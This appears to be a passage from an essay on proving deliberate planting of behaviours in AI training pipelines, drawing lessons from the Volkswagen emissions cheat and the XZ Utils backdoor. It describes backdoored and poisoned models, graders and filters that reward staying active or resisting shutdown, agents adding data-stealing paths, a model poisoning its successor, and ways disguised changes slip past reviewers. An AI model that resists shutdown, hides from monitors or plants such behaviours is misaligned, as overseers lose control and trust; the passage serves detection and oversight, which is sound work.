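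The analysts found the test detection code labelled "acoustic condition". The software initially treated every journey as one that might be a test. It compared the distance travelled since the start with pairs of curves that set upper and lower limits for each moment. Several of the pairs closely followed official tests. Once the distance had fallen outside the limits of every pair, the software treated the journey as ordinary and switched modes. Some later versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees, because drivers don't steer when a car is tested on rollers.

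Curves like these are very hard to explain as an accident, so the code was much stronger evidence of intent than the road measurements. The code also allowed a wider search. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that looked for comparisons with pairs of curves, and it flagged 406 of 924 software versions, taking under two minutes per version on average. Like a scanner built to detect only one kind of backdoor, the program could miss other methods. It was not designed to detect the simple timer that the analysts also found in a Fiat car.

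It was harder to tell from the code who was responsible. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had written the detection code and that the carmakers had switched it on through their settings. A reviewer who read the program without the numbers Volkswagen had entered would have seen a general tool for comparing a journey against a curve.

#### What the documents showed

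Internal records filled that gap. In May 2006, an engineer described the acoustic function in an email as pure "cycle-beating", meaning it served only to defeat the test, and warned colleagues not to use it in that form. Other engineers objected that autumn. At a November meeting, a supervisor heard what the software did, decided to go ahead, and in effect told those present not to get caught.

The cheating later caused a fault. In 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on their exhaust systems. Two supervisors who saw a document explaining this told the engineers to destroy it. The following April, one of those supervisors approved the steering-wheel check, which made the test detection more precise.

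These records establish that particular people knew the purpose, had the authority to stop it, and chose to continue. But the agreed statement mostly concerns supervisors below the management board, so it does not settle what the board knew. It also draws heavily on an investigation by a law firm that Volkswagen had hired, according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. Because Volkswagen was negotiating an admission, it had reasons to accept some facts more readily than others.

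In the two weeks between the employee's disclosure and Volkswagen's formal admission, a company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete files, and about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered. Some also asked an outside engineering company to delete its copies. An investigator of an AI developer should therefore copy the records before revealing what they suspect, and ask contractors for theirs. Contractors may also be suspects. The engineering company IAV agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million for helping design and test the cheating software, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v Volkswagen*.

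### The backdoor in XZ Utils

Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free package for compressing files. In March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test system were using too much processor time. One login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes tracing the delay to code in XZ Utils that intercepted the step where the login program checks a user's key. The code would probably have let an attacker into the machine.

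The attacker disguised most of the backdoor as compressed sample files for testing the program, one of them labelled as corrupt, and added these to the public source. The instruction that unpacked the files and built them into the program was only in the release package that Linux distributors download. Someone who read the whole public source would have found unreadable test files and nothing that ran them. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) notes that looking at the source revealed nothing amiss.

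A very careful reader might have asked why the project had added test files that no test used. Comparing the release package with the source, or building the program from the source instead, would have been more reliable. Checking the package's signature would not have helped. Liguori (2024), in *Re*, a reply to Freund's message, warned that the attacker clearly had the project's signing key and could have altered older packages too.

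The code and public mailing lists were enough to show that someone had planted this backdoor deliberately. It checked for tools that analysts use and stayed inactive when it found some of them. When it caused errors, someone using the maintainer's account discussed "fixes" on the mailing lists and changed the code to hide the errors. Freund therefore thought the maintainer was probably involved rather than the victim of a break-in. This evidence ties the attack to an account, but identifying the person or organisation behind it takes further work.

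The discovery also depended on slow logins, which the XZ backdoor caused by running extra code. A backdoor in a language model's weights would be unlikely to cause a similar delay, because the model performs much the same calculations for each token whether or not a trigger is present.

### Proof of intent at an AI developer

In both cases, investigators could eventually read instructions that had no innocent purpose. A model contains no such instructions, and Banerjee warns in a separate post that poisoned examples may leave no obvious trace in it. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* makes a similar point when it compares AI supply chains with XZ Utils. Investigators therefore have to look for readable evidence in the pipeline that produced the model and in what people wrote about it.

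The Volkswagen documents suggest looking for descriptions of a change's purpose, decisions to continue after an objection, and instructions to conceal. Each is stronger evidence of intent than the change itself. Deleted records are weaker evidence, because employees might also delete embarrassing records of an accident.

Unlike carmakers, AI developers have safety teams that plant backdoors in test models as part of their work, so a message asking someone to train a model that copies itself on a trigger may be an ordinary research request. To prove that someone planted the behaviour in a product, investigators have to connect the request to the released checkpoint. They could show, for example, that the same dataset was used to train both the test model and the released one, and then find out whether the person who added it to the released model's training data knew what it contained. Without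 evidence that the person knew, investigators cannot rule out that the dataset leaked from the research project by mistake.

### What a reviewer has to read

A reviewer who reads only the main training program will miss most of the places where a behaviour can enter.

| Part of the pipeline | What to read | What can be wrong although the code looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection and filters | Sources, rules, thresholds, and samples of what each filter kept and removed | A filter removes most examples of good behaviour |
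| Reward functions and graders | Scoring code, hidden tests, instructions to AI graders, and sample scores | An unwanted behaviour earns a higher score |
| Training environments | Task files, installed software, web pages the agent sees, and recorded runs | A routine task makes hiding or staying active useful |
| Checkpoint handling | Who can write to storage, and hashes taken at each hand-over | Someone swaps or edits a file between two stages |
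| Changes after training | Compression, merging, added weights, standing instructions, memory and tools | The released system differs from the tested one |

Microsoft's November 2026 publications show why the later rows need their own review. Minnich and colleagues treat datasets and checkpoints used after pretraining as separate ways to make a coding agent act maliciously, so clean data doesn't guarantee a clean checkpoint. Someone could also plant a behavior by editing neurons directly, which can take fewer than ten of them, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). This would leave no trace in the data or the training code, but the file would no longer match a hash taken when training ended.

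Training environments need review because agents often learn from records of their own work. Boisvert et al. (2025) showed that attackers can poison this process so that an agent later performs a harmful action when it encounters a particular phrase. The malicious content may be in the pages the agent visited rather than in the environment's code, so reviewers have to sample the recorded runs as well.

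#### How neutral code can teach a behaviour

Suppose an environment gives an agent a long task and a reward of 1 for finishing it. In 30% of runs, a message tells the agent to stop early. When nobody stops it, the agent finishes 90% of its tasks. Its average reward is then

if it obeys the message: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

if it finds a way to keep running: 0.9

Training will tend to favour staying active, a form of persistence, although no line of the code mentions it. The developer may have added the messages to make the tasks realistic and forgotten to reward the agent for stopping. Someone planting the behaviour deliberately could write exactly the same code. As with Volkswagen's curves, the important part is a setting, here the 30%, together with what the grader leaves out.

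Filters can have a similar effect. In another invented example, a dataset contains 1,000 conversations in which someone tells an agent to shut down. The agent complies in half and resists in half. A quality filter removes very short replies, and a reviewer who reads it sees only a minimum length. Because compliant replies tend to be short, the filter removes 90% of them but only 10% of the resistant ones, leaving 50 examples of compliance and 450 of resistance.

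There is a direct way to check for both problems. The reviewer collects recorded runs that show the unwanted behaviour and runs of the same tasks that do not, passes them through the filter and the grader, and calculates

advantage = average score with the behaviour − average score without it

In the shutdown example, the advantage is 0.27. The reviewer can only test for behaviours they already suspect, but self-copying, staying active and hiding from monitors are few enough to test for in every grader. A positive result shows what the training encourages, but it doesn't prove intent. OpenAI, for example, says it rewarded cheating by mistake before the Hugging Face break-in.

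*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested coding agents that rewrite their own tools. The benchmark included a backdoor but did not reward agents for writing it, and the agents did not develop tools that added it by default. The researchers then changed the grader's hidden tests so that only code with the backdoor passed, and agents evolved to add a path for stealing data to programs that otherwise worked correctly. These agents changed their tools rather than their weights, so this is only indirect evidence about training. It suggests that a reviewer who reads the task descriptions but not the hidden tests could miss the cause completely.

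### Approvals, logs and the code that ran

A common safeguard is to require a second person to approve every change. Suppose one in 200 people with approval rights would help a planter, the company assigns reviewers at random, and an honest reviewer misses a disguised change 30% of the time. The planter's chance of success is

1/200 + 199/200 × 0.3 ≈ 30%

Almost all of the risk comes from honest reviewers who miss the planted change, so the company would gain more by giving them better material to review than by vetting them more strictly. For a dataset, reviewers would see samples and test results as well as the file's name. Collusion matters much more if the person planting the change can choose who reviews it.

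Two-person approval offers little protection when the organisation itself wants the change. Volkswagen's engineers asked for approval and got it. But the request creates a record of who knew and who agreed, which is useful later if nobody can rewrite it. A developer can make rewriting detectable by linking the entries in its change log with hashes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Each hash depends on the previous one, so altering an old entry changes every hash after it. The developer cannot secretly replace last month's log if it sends the latest hash to an outsider every day. The hash cannot restore a deleted entry, so the outsider should also keep an encrypted copy of the log. The log will still leave out conversations held in person, and people may lie in the entries they write.

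A reviewer also has to confirm that the approved code is the code that ran. In XZ Utils, the released package differed from the readable source. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a similar gap that appeared in September 2026 in four leading AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex. The tools let users pin a plugin to one reviewed version and requested that version, but never checked that the files they received matched it.

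The machine that starts a training run should log hashes of the code, settings, installed software and data it has actually loaded. If an engineer types in the version number instead, the log only records what the engineer claims. The reviewer can build the software from the approved source and compare its hashes with those in the log. Repeating parts of the training would check the rest of the record. Even when everything matches, the reviewer still has to judge what the training teaches, because such records do not by themselves show that a system behaves safely, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, points out.

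### When AI writes the pipeline

These safeguards assume that people can read the changes they approve. According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If engineers spend as long on review as they did in 2024, each line now gets about a forty-fifth of the review time it got then.

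Developers can use AI models as reviewers too, but the reviewer has to be independent of the model that wrote the code. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of disguised changes, both will miss 4%. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss nearly all the changes that its own backdoor makes it write. A model from another company would be a better second reviewer, although both models could have learned the same blind spots from public code.

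In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how someone could alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it added a backdoor to the login program. The altered compiler would also add the same alteration to any new compiler it built, so the backdoor would survive even if all the source code was clean. A coding model with a planted behaviour could similarly replicate that behaviour without copying its own weights, by passing it on through the data, graders or environments it prepares for its successor.

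Changes made through an AI agent can also leave better evidence of intent than changes typed by hand, because the agent's log, if the company keeps one, records what the person asked for. Investigators should ask for these logs along with emails. Someone planting a behavior could still split the work into requests that look ordinary, such as one for an environment where 30% of runs include a message to stop.

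### When the developer is the suspect

If the developer itself may have planted the behaviour, its own reviewers cannot settle whether it did. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and because a misaligned model might already have tried to poison its successor. It proposes placing outside evaluators within the company.

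Two companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. They work in the company's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require some redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would each examine an agreed set of questions inside the company. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

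#### Whether the access reaches data and code

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that evaluators will help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. But evaluators given the same access as an employee can see only what that employee can. A company that guards against insiders should prevent most staff from opening every fine-tuning dataset or changing every grader, so a risk-assessment team may well lack access to some of them. To investigate planting, evaluators would need a right to read any dataset, grader, environment or change log they ask for, without first explaining their suspicion to the team that built it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have granted that right. OpenAI's assessors are also limited by the agreed scope, and METR's inquiry into the break-in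 had to leave out how the behaviour arose in training.

Reviewers may also be unable to publish some of their evidence. Anthropic cites training information as an example of what it cannot share publicly for commercial reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. In a case of suspected planting, the important evidence would be the training data and rewards, so the public might have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing what supports it.

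Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because its staff have social ties to AI companies, it has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. The last objection seems the most serious in a case of planting, since a guilty developer would have the strongest reason to withdraw access. But doing so would attract attention, and an evaluator who lost access halfway through an inquiry could tell the public. Access alone is also not enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

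Volkswagen's plea agreement gave an outside reviewer stronger powers. It required the company to accept an independent monitor for three years. Volkswagen could propose candidates, but the Department of Justice chose among them, and the company could not hire the monitor for at least two years afterwards. It had to give the monitor access to any records, facilities and employees reasonably requested within the monitor's remit. If it withheld something on legal grounds and the two could not agree, it had to notify prosecutors. But the monitor's job was to prevent a repeat of the offence, and prosecutors could impose these terms only because Volkswagen had already admitted guilt. An AI developer that is only under suspicion has not, so comparable powers would have to come from a law or from an agreement made before anything went wrong.

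#### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a planted behaviour years before any outsider could find it. Volkswagen engineers objected repeatedly to the company's emissions-cheating software from 2006, but according to the agreed facts, an employee first disclosed it to US regulators in August 2015. The regulators had by then collected suspicious measurements for over a year, and the employee explained what they meant.

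The long silence suggests that whistleblowers can't be relied on. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 40 people knew for nine years and that each had the same independent chance of telling a regulator in any given year. Since nobody did in 360 person-years, that chance was probably below 3/360, or about 0.8%. At that rate, if three people at an AI developer knew about a planted behaviour, the chance that any of them would report it within a year is at most about 2.5%. The true figure could be higher at a company where many employees worry about AI risk, or lower where they fear losing valuable shares.

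Someone planting these behaviors at an AI developer could probably also involve fewer people than Volkswagen did, especially if AI agents did most of the work. The employees who built the training environment might believe that it was routine. They could still report that someone had told them to skip a review, or that a dataset had arrived without explanation. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to hear such reports and check them against the logs, provided that employees may speak to the evaluator without a manager present and that the company cannot find out who has done so.
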